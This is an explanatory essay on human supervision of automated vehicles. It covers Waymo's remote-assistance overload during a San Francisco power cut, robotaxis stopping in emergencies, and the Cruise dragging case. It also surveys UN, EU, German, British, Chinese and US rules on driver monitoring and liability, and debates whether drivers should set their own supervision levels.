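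For the first few hours the cars had no notable problems. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, and some cars sat at dark intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo told the state regulator that it suspended the service about 55 minutes later and began parking its cars or sending them back to depots. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, later blamed both the scale of the blackout and the cars' cautious approach to dark traffic lights.

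Waymo says its cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic lights on the day of the December power outage in San Francisco. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, Wang (2026) reports that city officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. If most of those stops happened at dark lights, there was roughly one long stop for every four or five dark lights the cars crossed.

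A simple calculation shows how the staff could become overloaded so quickly. It is only illustrative, because it uses the staffing and fleet figures from February and assumes that every request takes 30 seconds of a worker's time. Each worker can then answer 120 requests an hour, so 70 workers can answer 8,400. The table compares a normal hour with an hour in which all 3,000 cars need help ten times as often:

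| | One request per car per hour | Ten requests per car per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour, if cars never had to wait | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Share of staff capacity | 36% | 357% |
| Workers busy on average | 25 | 70 |
| Average time to get an answer | About 30 seconds | About 15 minutes |
| Cars waiting at any moment | About 25 | About 2,160 |

The 15 minutes comes from dividing the workers' time among the cars. If 70 workers give 8,400 answers an hour, each of the 3,000 cars gets one about every 21 minutes. A car that needs help ten times per hour of driving drives for six minutes between requests, so it spends the other 15 minutes waiting.

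On an ordinary day, the requests come from unrelated events, so they are spread fairly evenly. At 3,000 an hour, about 50 arrive in a typical minute, and random variation rarely takes that above 70 or so. The staff can handle 140 a minute. A power cut can push requests past that limit because it gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once.

A blackout can overload the staff even if it affects only part of the fleet. Suppose 1,000 of the cars are in the blacked-out city and the other 2,000 keep asking for help once an hour. The staff can then handle 6.4 requests an hour from each car in the blackout. If each of those cars meets a dark traffic light every minute, they exceed that limit by asking for help at one in nine of the lights.

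The real capacity could be higher or lower. Many cars resolve a request on their own before a worker answers, which saves time. But not every worker can answer every type of request, and some would have been busy with collisions or calls from the police.

The overload also affected emergency services. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent long periods on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that one dispatcher waited 53 minutes. Waymo told regulators that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In its own filing, San Francisco counted three events that directly affected the fire department's response.

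Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure, Fortune (2025) reported. That is mostly fair, since the cars seem to have followed their programming. But programming them to ask for confirmation at dark lights was also a software decision, and Waymo had evidently not adjusted it for the size of its fleet.

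Waymo has since given its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce requests, but it also removes some human checks that Waymo originally thought worthwhile. Hiring more people would keep the checks, but most of them would have little to do on a normal day. Taking cars off the road sooner would also work and would probably have helped in December.

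An earthquake could be harder for driverless cars than a power cut, because the mobile network might fail along with the traffic lights, and cars might have to get around rubble without remote help. Koopman argued that regulators should require proof that companies can handle such conditions, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

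### When stopping is unsafe

A driverless car has to stay safe while it waits for help, and in San Francisco many cars did this by stopping in traffic. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a law professor, questions whether that should count. He argues that a car waiting for help is properly Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition. For years he has urged SAE to set a minimum standard for that condition, so that simply pausing in a lane or an intersection wouldn't be enough.

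A stopped car can be dangerous even if nobody hits it. After a fatal gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building, an empty Waymo blocked the road emergency crews were using, and a deputy constable had to get in and drive it away (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*). In March 2026, San Francisco officials told Waymo that moving its cars wasn't the city's job. Waymo agreed that companies were relying too much on first responders to move stopped cars, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA).

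*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects similar cases from news reports, hearings and public records. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. In 2024, several cars in Austin pulled over because of severe weather, as they were supposed to, but partly blocked traffic and a ramp. In 2026, another car in Austin stopped in the way of an ambulance heading to a mass shooting.

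They argue that the usual approach assumes a car makes a situation safer by moving less. Moving less works well when a sensor breaks on a quiet street, but much less well when other people need the road. They want cars to recognise police officers and firefighters, understand spoken instructions and gestures, and get more help from remote staff. The first two abilities would be particularly useful when the network is down or the remote staff are busy.

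The survey can't show how often stopping does harm, because nobody reports the many times when a car stops and prevents a crash. Some of the 11 entries in its table have little to do with stopping, such as one about a car driving at night without its headlights. But the cases still show that a company can't treat every stop as a success.

Sometimes a car should stop and stay where it is. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car began pulling over to get out of traffic. The woman was underneath it and was dragged about 20 feet.

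Pulling over after a minor collision is normally sensible, and the stalled Waymos in San Francisco should have done it. But when the Cruise car pulled over automatically, it caused further injuries because its software had interpreted the collision incorrectly. A person looking at the right camera images might have realised that the car must not move, but it moved without human approval. Tandon and colleagues note that Cruise didn't fully disclose the dragging at first. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

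Waymo's cars also pull over after a collision without waiting for a worker to confirm it. An alert should reach a worker in about 100 milliseconds, but the car can start moving before the worker has time to look. Waymo didn't explain in its letter how the car checks that nobody is underneath.

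## What does the law fix, and what does it leave to companies and drivers?

No US federal rule specifies when a driverless car may move after a collision, so Waymo decides this itself. Other countries' laws specify more, but they differ on who must supervise, which numerical requirements manufacturers must meet, and who is responsible when supervision fails.

Many of the numbers come from regulations that governments negotiate at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). In countries that apply them, an authority must approve each model before the maker can sell it. In the United States, makers certify their own cars, and NHTSA can order a recall later if it finds a defect. The UN regulations cover only the vehicle, and national law determines who pays after a crash.

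### Ten seconds to take over

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that drive on motorways. It originally allowed them only in slow traffic, but since January 2023 it has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h (81 mph).

The user may look away from the road, but the car must keep checking that they can take over. It must detect at least two signs that they can in the previous 30 seconds, such as blinking, open eyes or a deliberate movement of the head or body. If it doesn't, it must warn the user immediately, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must prompt them to take over.

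After a takeover request, the car keeps driving. If the user doesn't respond, it begins a controlled stop, normally at least ten seconds after the request. Someone who dozes off could therefore sleep for 45 seconds before the car issues a request, and normally for at least ten more before it begins to stop. At 130 km/h, the car would travel about 1.6 km in those 45 seconds. This is less alarming than at Level 2, because the system is responsible for detecting hazards throughout.

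Ten seconds is longer than the "several seconds" in SAE's definition, but it won't be enough for everyone. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study took 25.7 seconds to take over. For drivers like that, the regulation relies on the car to stop, possibly in its own lane.

### Hands and eyes at Level 2

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems. The driver must watch the road, and the car must warn them if they look away or let go of the wheel for more than about five seconds. If they ignore increasingly urgent warnings, the car must stop itself. Ford's BlueCruise already used a five-second limit for looking away in 2022, so this part of the regulation is no stricter than the limit in the car that crashed in San Antonio.

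In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed changes that allow hands-free driving on motorways and let the car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. On other roads, the driver's hands must stay on the wheel. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, argues in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that the changes invite drivers to stop paying attention. Its automation specialist, Frank Mütze, said that the human remains "100% legally responsible for every action the vehicle takes".

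Norway's representative also had reservations. He welcomed the better driver monitoring but thought the changes might bring these systems too close to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. The UN committee that votes on such rules adopted the amendments in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026).

A separate proposal from April would change the older version of the regulation so that cars need not prompt drivers to hold the wheel on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026).

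Requiring drivers to hold the wheel lets them start steering sooner than if their hands were in their lap, though it doesn't guarantee that they are paying attention.

### A distraction warning in every new European car

The European Union has a second rule, which applies even when the driver is doing all the driving. New models have needed a distraction warning since July 2024, and all new cars have needed one since July 2026. The car must warn a driver who keeps looking down, towards their lap or the lower part of the cabin:

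| Speed | Longest look before a warning | Distance covered in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 50 km/h (12 to 31 mph) | 6 seconds | Up to 83 metres (270 feet) |
| Above 50 km/h | 3.5 seconds | 126 metres (415 feet) at 130 km/h |

At motorway speeds, this is stricter than Ford's timer. But it times each look separately, so the San Antonio driver's last few looks, each 1.6 seconds or shorter, would not have triggered it. Drivers can also switch the warning off, although it comes back on the next time the car starts.

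In March 2026, the UN forum voted 35 to none to turn the EU's rule into a UN regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*. Other countries can now adopt the same requirements.

### The UN's rules for driverless cars

On 24 June 2026, the forum adopted its first worldwide rules for cars that need no driver. The rules require a maker to build a safety case, a documented argument backed by tests, to show that its system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. They don't prescribe every response the system must make (Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026)). The maker must test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It also needs a company-wide system for managing safety, and must keep monitoring and reporting on its cars after selling them, according to GlobalAutoRegs'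 *ADS*.

The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve cars before sale, including EU members, Britain and Japan. A parallel "global technical regulation" is for countries such as the United States and China, which must write it into their own law before it takes effect.

ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) dates the regulation's entry into force to late July 2026, which seems too early. New UN regulations normally take effect only after governments have had at least six months to object, which points to January 2027. The same delay should apply to the hands-free amendments.

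### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's road traffic law has allowed Level 4 vehicles in approved areas since 2021, ahead of UN rules for them, provided that each has a "technical supervisor". The supervisor must be a person, but may work remotely and doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly.

The supervisor's main job is to respond when the vehicle can't continue within its rules. The vehicle suggests a manoeuvre and sends the information needed to judge it, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. The supervisor must also shut the system down when necessary, and contact the passengers if the vehicle has stopped in a minimal risk condition. The vehicle must be able to reach that condition without the supervisor's help.

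This resembles Waymo's remote assistance, but German law makes a particular person responsible for the task. It has also required much higher qualifications. Under a 2022 ordinance, that person needed a driving licence and either an engineering degree or a technician's certificate in a relevant field. An engineer may understand fault messages better than most people, but it's less clear that a degree helps with recognising things on the road, such as a school bus. The law doesn't specify how many vehicles one person may supervise.

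The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner or operator, is liable to victims even when not at fault, up to €10 million for deaths and injuries in one crash. The keeper must also insure the supervisor. A supervisor who neglects their duties can still be liable, and the keeper's insurer may try to recover money from the manufacturer.

German law lets the user of a Level 3 car take their attention off the road, but they must take over at once if the car signals them to, or if it's obvious that the system can no longer handle the driving. A user who ignores the signal can therefore share the blame.

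The EU is also making it easier to sue manufacturers. Its new product liability rules treat software as a product and cover defects that a maker introduces through an update. They apply to products sold after 9 December 2026.

### Britain's user-in-charge

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car to drive itself if it can do so safely and legally without anyone watching it. The person in the driving seat then becomes a "user-in-charge" while the system is on.

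Police can't prosecute a user-in-charge for how the car drives. If it runs a red light, the company that obtained the authorisation is responsible, and regulators can fine it or withdraw the authorisation. The user is still responsible for things such as insurance and making sure children wear seat belts.

The user must also take over when the car signals them to. The Act requires enough notice for the user to prepare, but doesn't set a number of seconds. Once that time is up, the user is responsible for the driving again, even if they haven't touched the wheel. The car must still handle the situation safely if the user doesn't respond.

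Journeys without a user-in-charge need a licensed operator, which is responsible for oversight and for dealing with breakdowns. Under an older law, from 2018, when a car that is legally driving itself causes a crash, the insurer pays the victims first and can then claim from whoever was at fault, so an injured person doesn't have to prove what went wrong in the software.

The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. Until then, the person behind the wheel of a private car in Britain is still its driver. Even after that, a Level 2 system won't qualify as self-driving, however well it drives, because its maker relies on a person to supervise it.

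### China's standard for driver assistance

China has been writing separate mandatory standards for Level 2 and for the higher levels. In September 2025, its industry ministry published a draft standard for Level 2, which it calls "combined driver assistance", with a proposed start date of 1 January 2027. The draft required cars to check both the driver's hands and where the driver was looking. It also set tests for different kinds of system, from those that stay in one lane to those that follow a route through a city.

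A mandatory standard would make a big difference in China, where carmakers have competed to offer city driving at Level 2. They have had much more freedom over how closely to monitor drivers than European makers, who already have to meet Regulation 171.

The driver is responsible at Level 2. In China's Level 3 trials, the organisation using the car pays crash victims its share of the damages that compulsory insurance doesn't cover. It can then try to recover the money from the carmaker or software developer if they were at fault.

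### The United States

The United States has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring. A carmaker can sell a Level 2 system that checks only the steering wheel, or one that doesn't check the driver at all. The Department of Transportation has issued four versions of its automated vehicle policy, but the NTSB points out that they cover only Levels 3 to 5.

State law determines who is responsible for a crash. At Level 2, this is mainly the driver, but a jury can also hold the manufacturer responsible, as a Miami jury did with Tesla.

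The NTSB's letters of April 2026 asked regulators to fill several of these gaps. As well as guidelines from the Department of Transportation, the NTSB wanted NHTSA to require new cars with Level 2 capability to:

- monitor drivers well enough to catch repeated short looks away and phones held in front of the road;
- record whether the system was on, what alerts it gave and whether anything had failed;
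- notify the manufacturer automatically after a serious crash.

It also repeated its request that all new cars have technology that stops or limits drunk driving. In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to write a standard requiring this technology, but the agency has missed the legal deadline.

Shepardson reported that NHTSA said it would review the recommendations. The NTSB didn't sound hopeful about the one on recording data. It had made a similar recommendation in 2017, and it classified the response to the new one as "unacceptable" in the same report that introduced the recommendation. Board member Thomas Chapman accused NHTSA of a "lack of leadership" on driver assistance, according to Shepardson.

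The agency's work on driver monitoring is still at the research stage. National Law Review's *NHTSA Initiates the Process for a Contextual Driver Monitoring System Study* (2026) describes a simulator study with 48 drivers that the agency announced in June. The prototype monitoring system would combine the driver's gaze with information such as heart rate and whether the driver has looked at a particular hazard. Participants will read out strings of numbers from a tablet while driving, and in the last of four ten-minute drives they will have to act to avoid a crash.

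This addresses a weakness, because a monitor that knows where the hazard is could tell when a driver has looked at the road but missed the hazard. But forty minutes in a simulator can't show what happens after months of uneventful driving. NHTSA also doesn't need to finish this research before requiring something simpler, such as a limit on repeated glances away from the road.

Automatic emergency braking can help when supervision fails. A federal standard covers it, but carmakers may get longer to comply. Under the standard, a car doing 45 mph in the Philadelphia crash would have had to avoid the Elantra completely. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reported that NHTSA proposed in November 2026 to move the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed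 as much as expected".

### What Congress is considering

The House of Representatives has two main bills on the subject. The SELF DRIVE Act would set federal safety standards for automated vehicles, override state laws on them and allow cars without steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A subcommittee advanced it 12 to 11 in February. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted against it, but still expected the parties to agree eventually.

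The broader Motor Vehicle Modernization Act cleared committee much more easily, by 48 votes to 1, according to the tracking site CongressDocket. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes it as part of the House's work on a large transportation bill. The deadline for that bill was 30 September, but the House committee chair said in July that it wouldn't reach the floor until after the August recess (Ogozalek (2026), in *Graves*). Negotiations were still going on in mid-September (Wilson (2026), in *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*).

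Overriding state laws would matter a lot for driverless cars, because the states have done most of the regulating. California's DMV, for example, barred Waymo from freeways in November. A federal law could take that power away, depending on its final wording.

### California's remote staff

California's 2018 rules for driverless testing require a remote operator trained for the job and holding the right class of driving licence. The company must monitor the link to the car and be able to talk to its passengers. The state's DMV began rewriting its rules in 2025, with separate requirements for remote assistants and remote drivers.

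A state law in force since July 2026 addresses problems like those in San Francisco's power cut. A company must keep an emergency phone line staffed whenever its driverless cars are on the road, and the person who answers must know where the car is. Officials can tell a company to keep its fleet out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or stay away. During the power cut, Waymo took about 55 minutes to suspend its service.

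The same law lets police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Previously, officers had no driver to ticket.

### Which crashes get reported

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes. A Level 2 crash counts if the system was on within 30 seconds of it and if at least one of these things happened:

- someone died or went to hospital;
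- the crash involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- an airbag went off;
- a vehicle had to be towed away.

Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes, but since June 2025 they have had five days for all of them. Levels 3 to 5 have separate reporting rules.

The order applies only to crashes that a company knows about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks after it happened, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month after, when NTSB investigators contacted it. Ford's cars send data wirelessly, but the data don't show whether an airbag has gone off. Of the 35 crashes Ford reported up to December 2025, it learned of at least 16 from drivers or their representatives and at most two from wireless data.

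Tesla reported 2,439 crashes over the same period, about 85% of the total for all carmakers and 70 times as many as Ford. Tesla learned of 83% of them from wireless data. Its drivers may well use Level 2 more than Ford's do, but the difference in reporting makes the comparison almost useless. If two companies each had 1,000 crashes that met the criteria, but one learned of 90% of them and the other learned of 5%, the first would look 18 times as dangerous because it had better data.

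In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports supports NHTSA's plan to extend the order for three years but wants to close this gap. It argues that a company able to monitor its cars should be required to find out about their crashes. It also objects that companies can hide the software version, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and the description of what happened.

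### What the car remembers

A company that knows about a crash may still not know what happened, as with the missing recording from San Antonio. In Philadelphia, the module that stores the view ahead kept only two seconds from before the crash. The NTSB said that without Ford's help, neither it nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on.

Almost all new American cars have a crash recorder. In 2024, NHTSA extended the required recording from five seconds to 20 but didn't add any requirement to record data about automation. It had planned to consider that separately but dropped the plan in 2025. The NTSB contrasts this with the EU, where recorders in new cars must store what the safety systems were doing before a crash. UN Regulation 157 also requires Level 3 cars to record when the automated driving system was on and when it prompted the user to take over.

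ETSC says that no EU agency collects data on these crashes or investigates them, so Europe is "driving blind" compared with the United States, where regulators receive thousands of reports. European cars must store more of the important data that the American reports may lack, but nobody brings it together.

These gaps make it very hard to tell from crash reports whether one kind of supervision is safer than another. Researchers would need to know how far people drove with each system on, which the American order doesn't require companies to report, and where the drivers were looking. Even a complete list of crashes would leave out the times when supervision worked. If one maker warned drivers after three seconds and another after five, researchers couldn't tell from the federal crash data which limit saved more lives.

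### How much should the law specify?

The NTSB wants more detailed requirements because makers now decide for themselves how to balance safety against convenience. It found that telling drivers to pay attention has limited effect, so the design of the system matters more. ETSC makes a similar argument about hands-free driving. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, worries more about losing existing rules. He told Congress in January 2026 that some of the proposed changes were "anti-consumer gifts to industry" that would weaken federal powers and remove state protections (Brooks, 2026).

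The American government argues that too many rules would delay technology that could save lives. In *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* (September 2026), the US Department of Transportation promises to remove "unnecessary barriers" so that companies can build "faster, smarter and safer". Representative Gus Bilirakis, who chairs the subcommittee that advanced the SELF DRIVE Act, says automated vehicles could save lives by reducing human error.

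The same strategy also promises the first federal standards for how competently automated vehicles drive, and officials were already working on requirements for the vehicles' behaviour in July, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Jeff Farrah, head of the industry's trade group, praised the SELF DRIVE Act for offering "clear rules, strong safety standards" and certainty (Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*). Companies would much rather follow one national set of rules than fifty sets of state rules.

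The argument for flexibility is strongest for Level 4, because nobody can list every situation a driverless car will meet, and a response that is right in one could be wrong in another. It makes more sense to ask the company to prove that its car is safe, as the UN does, provided that the people checking the proof have enough expertise.

The case against fixed rules is much weaker for driver monitoring at Level 2. The limits of human attention don't change with each software update, and Euro NCAP already tests cars against specific time limits. But a rule has to cover more than the time limit. A law that set Ford's five-second limit but let the maker decide what resets the timer would still have allowed the San Antonio driver's pattern of quick looks.

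### The rules side by side

| Where | Who must supervise | Numbers fixed by rule | Who is responsible when supervision fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 (Level 2) | The driver, at all times | Warnings after about 5 seconds without eyes on the road or, where required, hands on the wheel | National law decides, usually the driver |
| UN Regulation 157 (Level 3) | A user who can take over | Two signs of availability every 30 seconds; normally at least 10 seconds to take over | National law decides |
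| EU distraction rule (all new cars) | The driver | Warning after 6 seconds at lower speeds, 3.5 above 50 km/h | National law decides, usually the driver |
| Germany (Level 4) | A technical supervisor, who can be remote | No limit on vehicles per supervisor; €10 million cap for deaths and injuries | The keeper pays victims; the supervisor or maker may also be liable |
| Britain (planned for 2027) | A user-in-charge who responds to requests, or a licensed operator | No takeover time in the Act | The insurer pays first; the authorised company answers for the driving |
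| China (Level 2) | The driver | Draft standard with hand and gaze checks, proposed for January 2027 | The driver |
| United States (Level 2) | The driver, under state law | None for driver monitoring | Mainly the driver; juries can also blame the maker |
| California (driverless) | The company and its remote staff | Two minutes to direct cars away from an emergency area | The company receives notices of traffic violations |

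## Should users be able to set their own level of supervision?

Most of these laws hold the driver of a Level 2 car responsible for what the car does, but the manufacturer decides how long drivers can look away before the car alerts them. Drivers who may end up in court over a crash have a reasonable claim to some say in how the car supervises them.

Drivers also differ in skill and need. A person who has driven the same highway for thirty years may not need the reminders that suit a new driver, and someone with slow reactions may want an alert sooner than either. Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, studied how people's control over their own attention affects the level of automation they prefer. They argue that letting people adjust automation could increase their trust in it and acceptance of it.

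Letting drivers relax the monitor slightly might also keep those who are annoyed by unwanted alerts from turning it off, and even a lenient monitor protects people better than one that is switched off.

### Adaptable and adaptive automation

Engineers faced the same question in cockpits and control rooms. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four kinds: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each kind to a different degree. Under the model, they choose the degree mainly by its effect on human performance, and then by factors such as the system's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision.

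A driver monitoring system does all four kinds of work. The camera gathers images, software estimates where the driver is looking, a rule determines whether to warn them, and the car sounds a chime or brakes. Letting users set the time limit would change only the rule. Even if the driver in the Philadelphia crash had picked the strictest limit available, the software would still have classified looking at a phone as watching the road.

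Researchers call automation adaptable if only the person can change its level during use, and adaptive if the system can change it too, for example when it detects that the person is losing concentration.

In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues tested both systems in two experiments with 40 students each. The students did three flight-related tasks at once: tracking a target with a joystick, managing the levels in two tanks, and watching an automated system for failures. Only the tracking task could switch between manual and automatic.

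In the adaptive experiment, scalp electrodes recorded brain activity, and software used it to calculate an engagement score every two seconds and switched the tracking task accordingly. In the adaptable experiment, students pressed the space bar whenever they wanted ten seconds of automatic tracking. In each experiment, half the students controlled the switching, through their brain signals or the space bar. Each of the others got the same sequence of switches as one of these students but had no influence over it.

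Students who used the space bar to choose when to get help made larger errors with the tanks than those who got the same help without choosing it (an average of 183 against 128), and they rated their workload higher (73 against 61). Bailey and colleagues' explanation is that deciding when to ask for help is an extra task. When they compared the two experiments, workload was 20.3% lower with the adaptive system, but performance did not differ significantly.

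This is evidence against making drivers adjust their supervision while driving, but much weaker evidence against letting them choose a setting once, while parked. Having a choice also didn't make the students lazy, since most of them used automatic tracking only about 7% of the time.

Other results are mixed. In a four-hour process-control simulation with 36 people, neither approach clearly improved performance, but those who set the level themselves were more confident and managed the system more actively. The best argument for adaptive automation may be that it helps people whose attitudes make them prone to complacency. In the brain-signal experiment, such students had a better grasp of what was happening when their own signals controlled the switching. Drivers with similar attitudes may be the most likely to choose a low level of supervision for themselves.

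### The risk to other people

A driver who relaxes their own supervision adds to the risk for other people, who had no say in that choice. Both Ford drivers survived their 2024 crashes with minor injuries, while the three people who died were in or beside the cars that the Fords hit.

Philosophers have debated a similar problem with "ethics settings", which would determine whom an automated car protects when it can't avoid hurting someone. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes a dial that lets passengers choose between altruistic, impartial and egoistic modes. Gogoll and Müller (2017) argued instead for one mandatory setting that minimises harm, as Bracanović explains in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*. Gogoll and Müller thought that personal settings would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice for themselves leaves everyone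 worse off.

Pan (2022) summarises their example in *Autonomous cars*. Suppose one car carries two people and the other carries one, and only one car's occupants can survive. If both cars minimise deaths, one person dies. If each car protects its own occupants, and either is equally likely to control the outcome, an average of 1.5 people die.

Now take one of the three, Johanna, who is equally likely to be in any of the occupied seats and whose setting controls the car she is in. The table shows her chance of dying:

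| | Everyone else minimises deaths | Everyone else protects themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimises deaths | 33% | 67% |
| Johanna protects herself | 17% | 50% |

Whatever the others choose, Johanna is safer if she protects herself. But if everyone does this, each person's chance of dying is 50% instead of 33%. Surveys from 2015 cited by Contissa and colleagues suggest that people feel this conflict: respondents approved of cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers.

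Attention reminders can create a similar problem. Suppose looser reminders give a driver $50 a year in convenience, but add $30 a year to that driver's expected crash costs and $60 to other people's. The driver comes out $20 ahead. If every driver loosens them and the added crash costs are spread evenly among drivers, each ends up $40 worse off. Pedestrians would also face more risk without gaining any convenience.

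Manufacturers could face the same problem. Contissa and colleagues expect that if makers chose the ethics settings, market pressure would push them to favour passengers, because passengers choose which car to buy or rent. Buyers can also notice annoying chimes on a test drive more easily than a slightly higher risk to strangers. A maker with strict reminders could therefore lose customers to one with looser reminders, even if most customers would be better off with both makers being strict.

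### Where the comparison breaks down

The conflict between drivers and other people is less severe over supervision than over an ethics setting, because an ethics setting determines who gets hurt, while watching the road usually protects everyone. If looser reminders added $60 to the driver's own costs in the example above, instead of $30, a well-informed driver wouldn't want them. The driver's share of the risk can also be large. Joshua Brown and Walter Huang both died in their own Teslas.

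A driver who chooses a dangerous setting may therefore be misjudging the risk rather than being selfish. Drivers have little information about the risk, because they can't see how far ahead the sensors will recognise a stopped car in the dark. Ford's manual didn't mention the cruise control's 65 mph cut-off for stationary vehicles. Experience doesn't help much with hazards that a driver may meet once in several years.

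The car would also act on an ethics setting directly, whereas an attention setting changes only the reminders the driver gets. A careless driver can satisfy strict reminders with quick looks at the road, and loose reminders don't prevent a careful driver from watching it.

Bracanović would rather leave ethics settings out of cars altogether. He argues that most people would choose selfish settings if they could set their own, and that mandatory settings would override people's moral judgement and sacrifice some of them to save others. These objections are much weaker against a minimum level of supervision, since making a driver look at the road doesn't sacrifice anyone. A supervision setting also can't be left out, because a driver monitor needs some time limit and somebody has to choose it.

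Contissa and colleagues see several advantages in letting passengers choose, but they think the law should restrict how selfish a setting can be. In a more detailed version of their dial, passengers give their own life a weight between 0 and 1, and the other person's life gets the rest. The car multiplies each weight by that person's chance of death and picks the option with the lower result.

Suppose a passenger sets the dial to give their own life a weight of 0.95 and a pedestrian's life 0.05. If the car carries on, it will certainly kill the pedestrian, for a weighted loss of 0.05. If it swerves, the passenger has a 10% chance of dying, for a weighted loss of 0.095. The car chooses the smaller loss and kills the pedestrian. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept this, and say that if a dial allowed an illegal choice, both the passenger and the manufacturer would be liable.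 They also think that selfish settings should lead to higher insurance premiums.

Both ideas would work for supervision. A maker that offered a ten-second limit could share liability for a crash in the ninth second, and an insurer could charge drivers more for choosing that limit. Either would give someone other than the driver a reason to care about the setting.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

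One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, and the plant's managers had decided to keep the reactor running despite a pipe that had caused trouble for weeks. She accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to treating their mistakes as the whole explanation.

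She found a similar problem in aviation. An autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the failure counts as the pilot's alone.

A driver-set limit could create the same problem in cars. Suppose a driver picks eight seconds from a menu of three, five and eight, and hits a stopped car after looking away for seven. The monitor worked as designed, and the manufacturer can point out that the driver chose the setting. But the manufacturer put eight seconds on the menu and chose the sensors and brakes. Ford similarly pointed to the driver when it told the NTSB, in its reply about speed in the Philadelphia crash, that drivers are always responsible for adjusting their speed.

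Taking the choice away wouldn't solve the problem, though. The San Antonio driver couldn't change Ford's timer, and the NTSB still gave his distraction as the main cause. That seems fair, because he had about 12 seconds to see the Honda. Elish's idea fits people who had no realistic chance to prevent an accident much better than it fits a driver who had time but didn't look. Between these extremes, the blame a driver deserves for a loose setting depends largely on whether they understood what it did.

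### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer a way to test this. They developed their theory mainly for autonomous weapons but meant it to apply to self-driving cars as well. They argue that having a person present isn't enough, especially if that person only presses a button when a light comes on. A system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions:

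- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the relevant facts.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand what it does and what effects it may have, and can understand why others might hold them responsible.

Software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs shows how tracking can fail. It did well only because most of the wolves were standing in snow. Ford's monitor had a similar flaw, because it checked where drivers' eyes were pointing rather than whether the drivers noticed hazards. Letting drivers change the limit from five seconds to three or eight would not fix this flaw.

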